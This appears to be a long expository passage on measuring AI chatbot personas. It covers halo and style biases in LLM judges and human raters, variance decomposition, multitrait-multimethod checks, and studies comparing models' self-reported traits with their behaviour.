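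Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, avoids some of the noise in ordinary ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times with some randomness, and at least one rating in five differed from that response's most frequent score. The judges also gave high ratings to most responses, so good and bad ones often tied. The weighted average can separate a confident 80 from an 80 that was nearly a 70. But it doesn't help if the judge has misunderstood the trait, because it averages over the judge's uncertainty, not over different opinions.

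Steering researchers often use the same judge to select the replies from which they calculate a trait's direction and to measure whether steering with that direction worked. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and kept only replies that scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence. If the judge gives high humour scores to replies with exclamation marks, the direction will be calculated from excitable replies, and the steered model will then score well for producing more of them. The researchers acknowledge that a judge may systematically favour certain ways of expressing a trait. They repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and compared GPT-4.1-mini's scores with human judgments.

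### What 91% agreement establishes

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the judge with people by showing them pairs of texts, one that the judge had scored below 20 for a trait and one above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and another on 173 of 190, or 91% in both cases. Agreement was lowest for humour, at 87% and 86%. Izawa and colleagues ran a similar check, with one text scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, and three people agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time on average.

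Guessing would give 50%, so these judges can clearly tell a very rude reply from one that is hardly rude. But the pairs leave out the middle of the scale, where replies are harder to judge, and even a fairly mediocre judge could reach about 90% agreement on extreme pairs. Suppose a person's impressions correlate only .5 with a judge's scores, and both follow a bell curve. If the judge's scores for two texts are three standard deviations apart (75 points, say, where the standard deviation is 25), the person will agree about the order 89% of the time, compared with 67% for pairs drawn at random.

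A high agreement rate also doesn't show that the judge can tell one trait from another. A judge could ignore the trait definitions and score every reply for general unpleasantness. When rating "impolite", it would give a high score to an insulting reply and a low score to a courteous one, and people would agree. They would also agree if, when rating "evil", it gave a high score to a reply that recommends keeping a lost wallet and a low score to one that recommends returning it. The judge would pass both checks even though it gave each reply the same score for both traits.

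Catching this judge would require pairs that differ in one trait and match in the other. A courteous reply that recommends keeping the wallet should score higher for "evil" and lower for "impolite" than a gruff reply that recommends returning it. Izawa and colleagues used this kind of control for a trait and coherence, but not for two traits. When they checked trait scores, both texts in a pair were highly coherent, and when they checked coherence scores, both strongly expressed the trait. Their results are therefore some evidence that the judge can separate a trait from coherence.

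The correlation of .91 reported in *PERSONA* comes from a more demanding check of how well a judge orders replies. For each of ten traits, such as "outgoing" and "careless", the researchers had the model answer five questions at four steering strengths, from suppressed to strongly amplified. Three experts and two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the 200 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing the strengths. Each judge's ratings had an average correlation of .91 with the experts' ratings, and no trait fell below .87. The average ratings were also close, at 3.28 for each judge and 3.29 for the experts.

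These correlations include replies with moderate scores, and the judges' average ratings matched the experts', so the judges were neither harsher nor more lenient. But steering had spread the replies over an unusually wide range. If ordinary replies differed half as much as the steered ones and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of .91 would fall to .74. With a quarter as much variation, it would fall to .48, close to the .51 that Contreras found for ordinary replies.

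The expert comparison has the same gap as the check on extreme pairs, since it correlates scores only for the same trait. The imaginary judge that rates only unpleasantness would also do well here on "careless" and "self-interested". To rule out this possibility, the experts and judges would each have to rate every reply on all ten traits. If the judges distinguish the traits, their "careless" scores should correlate much more with the experts' "careless" scores than with the experts' "self-interested" scores.

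Another experiment in *PERSONA* does test whether a judge can separate two traits. The researchers kept the steering toward "outgoing" fixed and varied the steering toward "compassionate". With each step, GPT-4.1-mini's agreeableness scores rose by an average of 5.3 points on the 100-point scale and its extraversion scores by 0.6, so it was not giving both traits the same score. The 0.6 could be a slight halo effect or a real change in how outgoing the replies were, and we can't tell which without human ratings of the same replies. The experiment also covers only one pair of traits, and agreeableness and extraversion may be easier to tell apart than honesty and helpfulness.

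The researchers also compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their average scores for a trait at a given steering strength never differed by more than 3.4 points out of 100. The results therefore probably don't depend on one company's judge, but three models that learned from similar text could make the same mistake. The averages can also be close even when the judges disagree about individual replies.

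### Halo and style effects in LLM judges

Most direct tests of halo in language models don't use personas. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 1,000 halo tests on each of 20 models as part of a larger study of management decisions. Each test had two versions of a situation that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. In its simplest form, their measure is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, with the sign set by the expected direction of the bias. A model that answered 4 without the detail and 6 with it would score (6 − 4) / 6 = .33.

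The average halo score was .34, while a program that answered at random scored −.02. All 20 models had positive scores, from .14 for the smallest Llama to .53 for a WizardLM-2 model. Because the researchers controlled the difference between the two versions, this is good evidence that an irrelevant favourable or unfavourable detail can change these models' answers. But newer models have replaced them, and making a manager's decision is quite different from reading a transcript and rating its warmth.

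*LLM Judges as Raters* tested for halo in judges that score several qualities of the same text, where it might matter more. The study measured the correlation that remains between a judge's scores after allowing for real differences between essays. Across the 12 judges, this residual correlation averaged .264 and ranged from .15 to .49.

Whether that is a lot depends on which people the judges are compared with. The judges' average was clearly higher than that of human raters who showed little halo and about the same as that of those who showed more (.26). It exceeded the pooled human figure of .148 by .116, just over the margin of .10 that the researchers had set in advance. But on two essay sets where the researchers could compare the judges with individual human raters, the judges showed less halo. Their median was .19 on one set, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and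 .37 on the other, compared with .53 and .59.

*LLM Judges as Raters* therefore shows that models are subject to halo, but not whether they show more of it than people do. The wide range among the judges matters more to a library, because switching judges could reduce halo more than replacing people with a model would. Essay scores might also understate the problem for personas, because a chatbot's friendliness is aimed at the reader and may affect how a judge scores the chatbot's honesty.

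There is little evidence on how length, style and flattery affect trait ratings of personas. Izawa and colleagues noticed that steering toward "passionate", "humorous" and "sycophantic" often produced incoherent replies full of capital letters and without line breaks. They suspect that the steering amplified emotional intensity. A judge could find little evidence of passion in these replies besides the capital letters. Length may also affect ratings, since a longer reply has room for more warm phrases and more reservations.

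The library can test its judge by changing one feature of a reply at a time. It could take thirty replies with correct answers about opening hours and write a second version of each that adds a compliment to the visitor but keeps the same facts. The judge should then rate the accuracy of all sixty, each in a separate chat. If the versions with compliments score higher, flattery has affected the accuracy ratings, because the facts are identical. The library could also test the effect of length by adding polite filler, and of formatting by removing bold type and exclamation marks.

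This test works only for traits that the change doesn't affect. For example, a compliment may be part of what makes a reply warm, so a higher warmth score would not be a mistake. The library therefore needs a definition of what counts as evidence for each trait before the test can be used. Writing good anchors requires the same definition.

### Comparing traits within one persona

Raters usually compare different targets on the same trait, but *Open Character Training* (2025) compares different traits within the same model. The project fine-tunes models to adopt a persona described in a written "constitution". It measures which traits a model prefers to express instead of relying on self-reports, because earlier studies, including Zou and colleagues', had found that self-reports correlate only weakly with people's impressions. The researchers call these the model's revealed preferences and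 report them as Elo scores, as in chess.

In an Elo ranking of traits, a trait gains points when the model expresses it in preference to another and loses points when the other wins. With the usual chess formula, the expected share of wins for trait A over trait B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

If "patient" has 1,600 points and "humorous" has 1,400, the model should favour "patient" in 76% of their contests (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5))). A trait earns more points for beating a high-scoring trait than a low-scoring one, so the ranking can cover a long list of words without testing every pair equally often.

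After character training, the traits that the constitution encouraged scored higher and opposing traits scored lower. Scores were also much more widely spread, which means the models had stronger preferences among traits. Models that started out different developed similar preferences after training toward the same persona.

In these results, training moved the scores in the intended direction, as it should if they measure character. Users might not notice the same changes, though. Testing that would require people to read ordinary conversations from before and after training without knowing which were which. A person or model also has to judge which trait a reply expresses, so the ranking needs the same checks as any other judge's scores.

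The comparison limits one kind of halo effect, because a judge that favours a model can't score it high on every favourable trait when raising one trait's score lowers another's. But the judge could still bias the result by preferring flattering words, such as "patient" over "timid", when a reply is ambiguous. The matched pairs that Okada and colleagues used for self-reports would help here too.

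Elo scores are also relative, because they compare a chatbot's traits only with one another. If training made a chatbot kinder and more patient by the same amount, the gap between those two scores would not change. A chatbot whose highest score is for "honest" may still give visitors wrong information every day. A library choosing between two chatbots would need to rate both on the same trait.

The same caution applies to any character scores in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. A reader should look for the judge's identity and instructions, the source of the conversations, and a comparison with human ratings that includes moderate scores. If the judge and the model come from the same developer, it also helps to check whether the judge had information identifying the model it was scoring.

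## Estimating how much of a rating is halo

Readers who call a chatbot both honest and warm may have noticed two separate qualities, or they may just like it. A researcher can't tell which from one chatbot's scores. To estimate halo, the researcher needs every rater to judge every persona on every word and to report separately how much they like each persona. The library would have to include other personas, so raters have more than one to judge, though some could be its own chatbot under different prompts.

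### Why one reader per chatbot is not enough

Suppose three readers rate three chatbots for honesty:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Chatbot B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Chatbot C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three readers put A one point above B and B one point above C. They differ only in how generous they are. If each chatbot had just one reader, with Reader 3 rating A, Reader 2 rating B and Reader 1 rating C, every chatbot would score 3. If Readers 1 and 3 swapped places, the scores would be 5, 3 and 1, and the gaps would look twice as large as they are. No statistical method can correct either set of scores, because with one reader per chatbot, differences between chatbots can't be separated from differences between readers.

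Leising and colleagues base their analysis of correlated ratings on this one-rater-per-target design, which includes self-reports as a special case. Adding more rater-target pairs doesn't solve the problem, because some raters are still more generous than others, which makes ratings on different flattering words correlate.

Having everyone rate everything also helps satisfy an assumption that Leising and colleagues make for simplicity, that all raters know the same things about a target. This is rarely true of someone's friends and coworkers, but the library can make it nearly true by giving all its readers the same transcripts.

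### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory splits the variance of a set of ratings into parts, one for each factor that varied and one for each combination of factors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it to AI systems that several judges score on the same test items. If we replace the systems with personas and the items with trait words, each rating is the overall average plus the eight parts below. The table assumes that half the words are unflattering and that the researcher reverses their scores, so that a high score is always favourable.

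| Part | What a high value means | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | All raters favour this persona on all words | Real good qualities, or liking that raters share |
| Rater | This rater favours all personas on all words | Generosity toward chatbots |
| Word | All personas score well on this word | A common quality, or an undemanding word |
| Persona × word | Raters agree that this persona stands out on this word | Mostly substance |
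| Persona × rater | This rater favours this persona on all words | Private attitude |
| Word × rater | This rater scores all personas high on this word | A personal reading of the word, or a habit of agreeing |
| Persona × word × rater | This rater sees this quality in this persona | Individual judgment |
| Repetition | The same rater's answer changes | Noise |

A rater's habit of agreeing with any adjective belongs in the word × rater term, because it raises the score for "warm" and lowers the reversed score for "cold".

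The division doesn't fully separate substance from attitude. Attitude affects strongly evaluative words more than mild ones, so some shared liking ends up in the persona × word part. Separating real quality from popularity in the persona part requires other evidence.

A single rating per combination also makes it impossible to separate noise from individual judgment. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore uses three runs of each judge. Human readers could rate some of the transcripts again a few weeks later.

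These parts show where extra effort would help. As with the essay judges, averaging over four readers cuts the persona × rater variance to a quarter, but lengthening the form from 10 words to 100 doesn't change it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* also says that only more judges reduce this kind of error in benchmarks. The number of personas matters too, because six chatbots provide only five independent differences for estimating how much personas vary, even with thousands of ratings.

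The rater can account for more of the variation in scores than the person being rated. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) created 880 LLM raters by combining 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules. Each rated 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. In an analysis of 330 of them, stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5% of the variance in scores, and the choice of model for 30.0%. The dependability of a score from one model with one setup was .11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to .53.

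Those figures are too pessimistic for comparing chatbots that all have the same judge, because they include the judge's overall severity as error. The components involving the interviewee made up 31% of the variance. If only those are counted, the dependability of a single setup is about 10.5 / 31 = .34, which is still poor. Depression interviews are also quite different from chatbot transcripts.

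Lin's raters had a median Cronbach's alpha of .91, but a rater's alpha had almost no correlation (.02) with how well it identified people above the screening threshold for depression. Lin points out that a model can rate all the symptoms consistently from one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. The same pattern in trait ratings would be halo.

### Are "honest" and "warm" separate?

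*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the standard way to check whether ratings distinguish two traits. A multitrait-multimethod matrix contains all the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. Different raters or groups of raters can count as different methods.

Campbell and Fiske use four criteria. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods, and more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. The pattern of correlations between traits should also be similar for every method.

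Many measures fail to distinguish one trait from another. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated .74, nearly as high as the reliability of either rating (.80 and .82). But the honesty ratings correlated only .12 with a word-association test of honesty and .14 with the corresponding test of courtesy. The honesty test's low reliability (.38) only partly explains the .12 correlation, since measures with reliabilities of .80 and .38 could correlate up to √(.80 × .38) = .55.

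Another of their examples shows halo and substance in the same ratings. Peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people. The two ratings correlated .66, while objective measures of intelligence and effort correlated only .10. The intelligence ratings correlated .46 with measured intelligence, but they also correlated .46 with measured effort. The peers had picked up real differences between people, but they hadn't separated intelligence from hard work.

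The library could use its readers and a panel of LLM judges as the two methods. The invented figures below illustrate reassuring and worrying results.

| Correlation across chatbots | Separate traits | One overall impression |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' "honest" with judges' "honest" | .60 | .60 |
| Readers' "warm" with judges' "warm" | .65 | .62 |
| Readers' "honest" with judges' "warm" | .20 | .57 |
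| Readers' "warm" with judges' "honest" | .20 | .58 |
| Readers' "honest" with readers' "warm" | .45 | .75 |
| Judges' "honest" with judges' "warm" | .40 | .80 |

The top two rows are almost the same in both columns, so a report that gave only those correlations would look equally good in either case. In the right-hand column, readers and judges agree about which chatbots are good, but the readers' honesty scores predict the judges' warmth scores almost as well as they predict the judges' honesty scores. The left-hand column still has some halo, since the correlations within each method (.45 and .40) are higher than those across methods (.20).

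Some traits are easier to measure separately than others. Campbell and Fiske analysed ratings of 124 clinical psychology students on 22 traits. For "talkative", teammates' ratings correlated .82 with the assessment staff's and .43 with the students' own. For "trustful", the correlations were .26 and .11. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own, so the .82 is probably too high.

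The right-hand pattern can also appear when two traits really go together. In Lin's study, only 4% of the raters gave scores that were significantly more closely related to depression than to post-traumatic stress. But people's own questionnaire scores for the two conditions correlated .84, so the data could hardly have separated the two. To avoid this problem, the library should include some chatbots that are blunt but accurate and some that are charming but careless with facts.

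### Adding a halo factor

Researchers can also estimate halo from the ratings themselves by adding a factor to a factor analysis. Flattering words load positively on this factor and unflattering words negatively, whatever trait they describe. Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, used such a model with ratings from several sources and found that halo was mostly unique to each rater. In self-ratings, it was closely related to self-esteem and stable over short intervals. They concluded that people really did see themselves too favourably, rather than just marking the scale generously. Because halo was stable, asking someone the same questions twice is unlikely to expose it.

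Ulrich Schimmack later published a model of this kind for the Big Five Inventory on his blog, Replication Index. "Considerate and kind" loads .62 on agreeableness and .29 on the evaluative factor. "Lazy" is less useful, because it loads almost as strongly on the evaluative factor (−.45) as on conscientiousness (−.52).

Squaring a loading gives the share of variance that the factor explains. For "considerate and kind", agreeableness explains 38% and the evaluative factor, or halo, explains 8%. For the whole agreeableness scale, the shares are 61% and 19% (loadings of .78 and .44), so adding items raises both. The habit of agreeing with items regardless of content nearly disappears, its loading falling from .23 to .04, because the scale includes reverse-keyed items. The conscientiousness scale loads .42 on the evaluative factor, so halo alone should produce a correlation of .44 × .42 = .18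 between the two scales, compared with the observed .25.

Schimmack treats the evaluative factor as bias, but some psychologists think such a factor reflects real differences between people with more and less desirable personalities. A model of one person's self-ratings can't settle the dispute. Leising and colleagues cite two findings that favour the view that the factor reflects the rater's attitude. When people described themselves on 30 sets of words like Peabody's, the general factor grouped words with the same tone but opposite meanings, such as "assertive" and "modest". In another study, more neutral wording reduced an index of the general factor's strength from .53 to .27. The index may have stayed above zero because part of the factor is real, or because the new wording wasn't fully neutral.

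Halo-factor models are also difficult to use. Marsh and colleagues note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that complex models of multitrait-multimethod data often fail to reach a solution, and that researchers disagree on how to specify them. With only about twenty chatbots, the library would do better to inspect the matrix directly.

### Correcting for liking

Asking readers how much they like each chatbot provides a more direct measure of attitude. Suppose that across many chatbots, ratings of "honest" and "warm" correlate .60, and each correlates .70 with liking. If liking were the only connection between them, they would correlate .70 × .70 = .49. The partial correlation estimates what remains after removing liking from both:

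(.60 − .49) / (1 − .49) = .22

The same figures could come from ratings with no halo at all, even though most of the original correlation seems to be halo. Suppose careful developers make chatbots that are both honest and warm, so the two qualities really do correlate .60. Readers recognise both qualities perfectly and like the chatbots that have them, which can easily make liking correlate .70 with each rating. The right answer is then .60, but the formula still gives .22 because it removes everything the ratings share with liking, including the honesty that made readers like the chatbot.

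The correction can also remove too little, because a single question about liking is a noisy measure of attitude. If its reliability is .70, the .49 in the formula should be .49 / .70 = .70, and the partial correlation becomes (.60 − .70) / (1 − .70) = −.33. Small changes in the assumptions can turn a weak positive relation between honesty and warmth into a negative one.

When every reader has rated every chatbot, the library can make a safer correction by subtracting each chatbot's average honesty and liking ratings from each reader's ratings of it, then comparing what is left. If readers who like a chatbot one point more than the average reader also rate it .2 higher for honesty, private halo adds about .2 to the honesty rating per point of liking. The chatbot's actual honesty can't explain the difference, because all the readers saw the same transcripts. The estimate may still be too high,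 because a reader who noticed a false statement that the others missed may have both liked and trusted the chatbot less as a result.

This correction doesn't remove the effect of liking that all readers share. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change readers' attitudes without changing the transcripts. Leising and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave worse ratings to strangers who they believed had rated them badly, although they had seen these strangers only in videos. The library could tell half its readers something likeable about a chatbot's maker and check whether they rate the chatbot as more honest than the other readers do. The experiment with labels on research proposals did something similar with LLM judges.

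### What Leising and colleagues recommend

Leising and colleagues review many other remedies and conclude that most studies will need a combination. They consider direct observation the most straightforward, because without a rater there is no attitude, response style or overlap in word meanings to distort the measurement. But it takes much more work, and somebody still has to interpret the results. Many qualities people care about are also mixtures of behaviours that only a rater's judgment combines.

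Using several raters does not remove shared liking or overlap in meaning. Repeating the ratings over time removes the effect of passing moods but can make stable attitudes more prominent. Leising and colleagues are more positive about neutral wording, which weakens the general factor without significantly reducing how well scores predict other things. Descriptions of specific behaviour may reduce overlap in meaning, but they know of no study that has tested this.

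Raters' reports of how much they like a target may help estimate halo. In one study, how much raters said they liked the average target correlated .55 with how favourably they rated people overall. Scales that try to detect overly favourable answers have done worse. Adjusting ratings for scores on these scales has mostly failed to make the ratings more accurate, and in several studies it lowered agreement between raters. This may be because some people really do make a better impression than others, and the adjustment removed that real difference, as it did in the honesty example.

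Their advice is almost always to measure raters' attitudes and the words' tone and overlap in meaning, and to control for raters' habit of agreeing with items. The table gives a procedure for doing this with personas.

| Step | Has anyone tried it with AI? |
|---|---|
| Include personas in which the traits come apart | Partly: *PERSONA* varied one trait while holding another fixed |
| Measure the words' tone and overlap in meaning | Tone, yes, with models rating words for people; overlap apparently not for personas |
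| Give every rater the same texts and ask about one trait at a time | Yes, with LLM judges of essays |
| Ask separately how much raters like each persona | Apparently not in a study where all raters judged all personas |
| Repeat some of the ratings | Yes, with LLM judges |
| Divide up the variance | Yes, for benchmarks, essays and interviews |
| Compare people and LLM judges in a full matrix of traits | Apparently not for personas |
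| Report correlations with and without the correction for liking | Apparently not |

*LLM Judges as Raters* found that using a separate call for each quality halved the halo in the judges' scores, which is the evidence for asking about one trait at a time. It also found that repeating the calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

Most of the work is reading the conversations. If 12 readers rate 20 chatbots on 10 words, they give 2,400 trait ratings and 240 liking ratings. With five conversations per chatbot, each reader must read 100 conversations. LLM judges would spare people this reading, but it isn't clear what a model's answer to a question about liking would measure. A rating of overall quality could replace the liking rating, but then the correction would be even more likely to remove real differences.

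The library should also analyse its readers and its LLM judges separately before comparing them, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did with two human raters and seven AI raters. If it pools them, a difference between people and models will look like disagreement among individual raters.

After a judge is updated, a newer chatbot might look more honest only because the judge has become more lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five changes of model version made the judge harsher or more lenient, and rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. The library could keep 20 transcripts to rescore after each update.

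## Testing ratings against the model's behaviour

Ratings are still opinions, however carefully a library removes halo from them. To learn whether a chatbot that scores high for patience will be patient with the next visitor, the library has to compare the scores with how the chatbot behaves. A model's self-report might predict its behaviour, and so might ratings from people or LLM judges who have read some of its conversations. The library needs to test each separately, because readers' ratings may predict behaviour even when a self-report questionnaire doesn't.

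### Choosing the conduct to count

The behaviour used to test a rating should be about as broad as the trait. "Patient" covers repeated questions, muddled requests and abuse, so one dispute about a fine is too narrow a test. The chatbot may simply have been instructed to end such conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research on people in which broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour, while the intention to do a specific thing correlates about .47 with doing it. The library can therefore either test patience in many situations or replace "patient" with an item about fines.

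Using many situations also makes the criterion more reliable. Suppose a chatbot's civility in one awkward situation correlates .1 with its civility in another. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, with situations in place of items, a single situation has a reliability of .1 and the average of 20 situations has a reliability of .69. Even a perfect measure of civility could therefore correlate at most √.1 = .32 with civility in one situation, but up to √.69 = .83 with the average. The average doesn't show in which situations the chatbot is civil, but it is the right thing to compare with a single trait score.

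Whoever scores the conduct should not know the ratings or be the judge that produced them, because the same halo effect would then bias both scores. A simple count avoids this bias but can measure the wrong thing. To check how guarded models were, Contreras counted stock refusal phrases in their replies. People tended to rate the models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (a correlation of −.42). The prompts invited caution rather than outright refusal, and the count had apparently picked up polite deflections, so Contreras did not interpret it.

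Checking a phrase count against human ratings makes sense when the aim is to test self-reports. It would be circular if the aim were to test the human ratings, because a count kept only if it agrees with those ratings can't show that they are right. To test the human ratings, someone has to read the counted phrases in context and judge how they are used.

### Twenty-five models and twenty prompts

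Earlier comparisons of self-report with behaviour had a possible excuse for failing, which is that they used questionnaires written for people. Contreras, in a single-author preprint, tried to remove it with 300 items about the behaviour of language models, of which 240 were statements and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. From the answers to the statements, Contreras derived five scales:

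- responsiveness (adapting to users, structuring answers, engaging)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution, and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original, confident, opinionated answers)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help)

To test behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four per scale, that invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it. One asked for restaurant recommendations, a request that a model can answer with or without giving an opinion. Each of the 25 models answered each prompt five times, which gave 2,500 replies. The 151 human raters rated 300 of these replies, giving 906 ratings that each covered all five traits. A panel of three LLM judges rated all 2,500, and no judge rated models from its own company.

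An earlier version of the preprint failed to reverse some items that ran against their scale. It reported a positive correlation for guardedness that disappeared when Contreras fixed the mistake. The corrected results are:

| Scale | Self-report with people | Self-report with judges | People with judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
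| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

People and judges agreed more about guardedness than about any other trait, so models do seem to differ visibly in how cautious they are, but their self-reports don't follow those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

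With only 25 models, each of these correlations is imprecise. The 95% interval for the average of .09 runs from −.07 to .18, which rules out a moderate relationship on average, though individual traits could still have one. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

The breadth of the prompts may also matter. Sixteen of the 20 were meant to bring out something other than guardedness, and a restaurant question gives a model little reason to be careful. On the four prompts meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation between self-reported guardedness and people's ratings was .35 instead of −.14. Contreras treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on six to nine ratings per model and the interval includes zero. The correlation for responsiveness fell to −.42 on its own four prompts, but the reliability of people's ratings there was about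 zero, so that figure means very little.

Verbosity is the one trait on which self-reports and people's impressions seem to agree. Words per reply, which can be counted without raters, correlated .12 with self-reported verbosity, .44 with people's ratings and .87 with the judges'. The judges' verbosity score therefore measures little more than length. The low correlation with self-reports may not be another failure of self-report, because the self-report scale is mainly about unrequested extras, and a long reply may contain none. Self-reported verbosity correlated somewhat better with the number of disclaimers (.26) and of offers to continue (.35), though only the interval for offers excluded zero, and only just. The scale also has few reverse-keyed items, so directional response bias may have affected it.

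Another result suggests that the problem begins in the models' self-reports. The 60 scenarios, in which models predicted which response they would choose, covered the same tendencies as the 240 statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. If a model's general description of itself doesn't match its own predictions for particular cases, it is unlikely to match what the model does.

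### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Noise in the criterion could also keep these correlations low. Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation, published in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the criterion)

The models' self-reports hardly changed between the first 15 runs and the last 15, so their reliability is close to 1 and makes almost no difference. For guardedness, the calculation is then:

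−.14 / √.62 = −.14 / .79 = −.18

If self-reported guardedness really correlated .50 with how guarded the models seem to people, then by the same formula Contreras should have observed a correlation of about .50 × .79 = .39. The 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from −.49 to .16, which excludes .39, so noisy ratings do not plausibly explain the failure. The corrected correlations for responsiveness (.26), boldness (.14) and deference (−.18) are also small.

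For verbosity, the ceiling is √.31 = .56, and dividing the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of .71. The correction also widens the interval, from −.18 to .70 before correction to −.32 to 1.25 after it, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. The reliability of .31 is also an estimate. If the true figure were .50, the corrected correlation would be .57, and if it were .20, it would be .89. The corrected correlation of .71 is a reason to test verbosity again with more models and more raters.

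Contreras estimated reliability by dividing each model's ratings into random halves and comparing them. Two people who read the same reply could end up in different halves, so anything odd about that reply can raise the estimate, as can any liking that the raters share. Reliability over new prompts is probably lower than .62, so the right correction would be larger, but a correlation near zero would still be too small to be useful after correction.

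The choice of reliabilities in the formula depends on the purpose. To find out whether two measures concern the same trait, a researcher should correct for noise in both. A library that wants to know how far it can trust its readers' scores should correct only for noise in the criterion, because it will have to use the readers' scores as they are.

### When judges agree with the self-report

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings and .18 with people's ratings. Anyone who checked the questionnaire only against the LLM judges would have concluded that it worked fairly well.

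Part of the gap is due to noise. The judges rated every reply, while people rated 300. Correcting for the reliability of people's ratings raises the correlation from .18 to .26, which is still about half of .53. A single test of the difference between the two correlations gave p = .042, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of all five traits.

Contreras also checked whether all three correlations could be explained by a single quality that everyone perceived, some more clearly than others. If so, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59 = .31. The observed correlation was .18, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

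The agreement between the judges and the self-reports doesn't seem to come from obvious features of the text. Their correlation rose from .53 to .67 after Contreras removed the effects of length, formatting and exclamation marks. The preprint's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that the judges and the models they rated learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Whether or not it is right, adding more LLM judges can't expose an error that all of them share.

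### Card games, advice and probabilities

Three other groups compared self-reports with behaviour in different ways. *The Personality Illusion* tested 12 models trained as assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw a user's opposing opinion and answered again. The remaining tasks measured stereotyped word associations, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its confidence stayed the same on review.

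The researchers took their predictions from studies of people. For instance, agreeable people conform more, so agreeable models should change their answers more often. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, where guessing would give 50%. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all associations were in the predicted direction, and it was the only model whose interval excluded 50%.

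These results show that human associations between traits and tasks don't carry over to models. A model rated "agreeable" may still be agreeable, because a chatbot can be kind to everyone and still keep its view on a dilemma. An experiment with personas gave a more troubling result. Prompts that described an agreeable character strongly raised self-reported agreeableness in all three versions the researchers wrote, but had little or no consistent effect on whether the model gave in to the user. Prompts for self-control raised self-reported self-control without reliably changing the number of cards. Zou and colleagues found that users easily noticed an agreeable prompt, so such prompts probably change a model's manner more than its choices.

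*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched statements to conduct more closely. The researchers took 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded those that could apply to giving advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement about recommending that to others. A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each of the 155 usable statements. Each scenario had one course of action that fits the statement and one that opposes it. Three people checked every scenario, which left 2,262.

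Each of 25 models gave advice in its own words 20 times per scenario, and an LLM judge matched the advice to one of the two actions. Matching advice to an action is much simpler than rating a trait, and the judge agreed with the researchers in all 100 cases they checked. Ten people also chose the action they preferred. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, but all ten people preferred to wait.

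The comparison with self-report left out one-sided scenarios like this and kept those where fewer than 70% of people agreed. A model that generally favours quick decisions may still advise against an obviously reckless one without its self-report being wrong. Every model rated itself below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in the remaining scenarios.

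That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the middle of a seven-point scale and an even split across a set of dilemmas are not the same neutral point. A model could fairly rate itself as cautious and still favour the quicker option in 55% of close calls. Comparing models with one another avoids this problem. If self-reports were informative, the models that rated themselves as more impulsive should have given more impulsive advice, but Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait.

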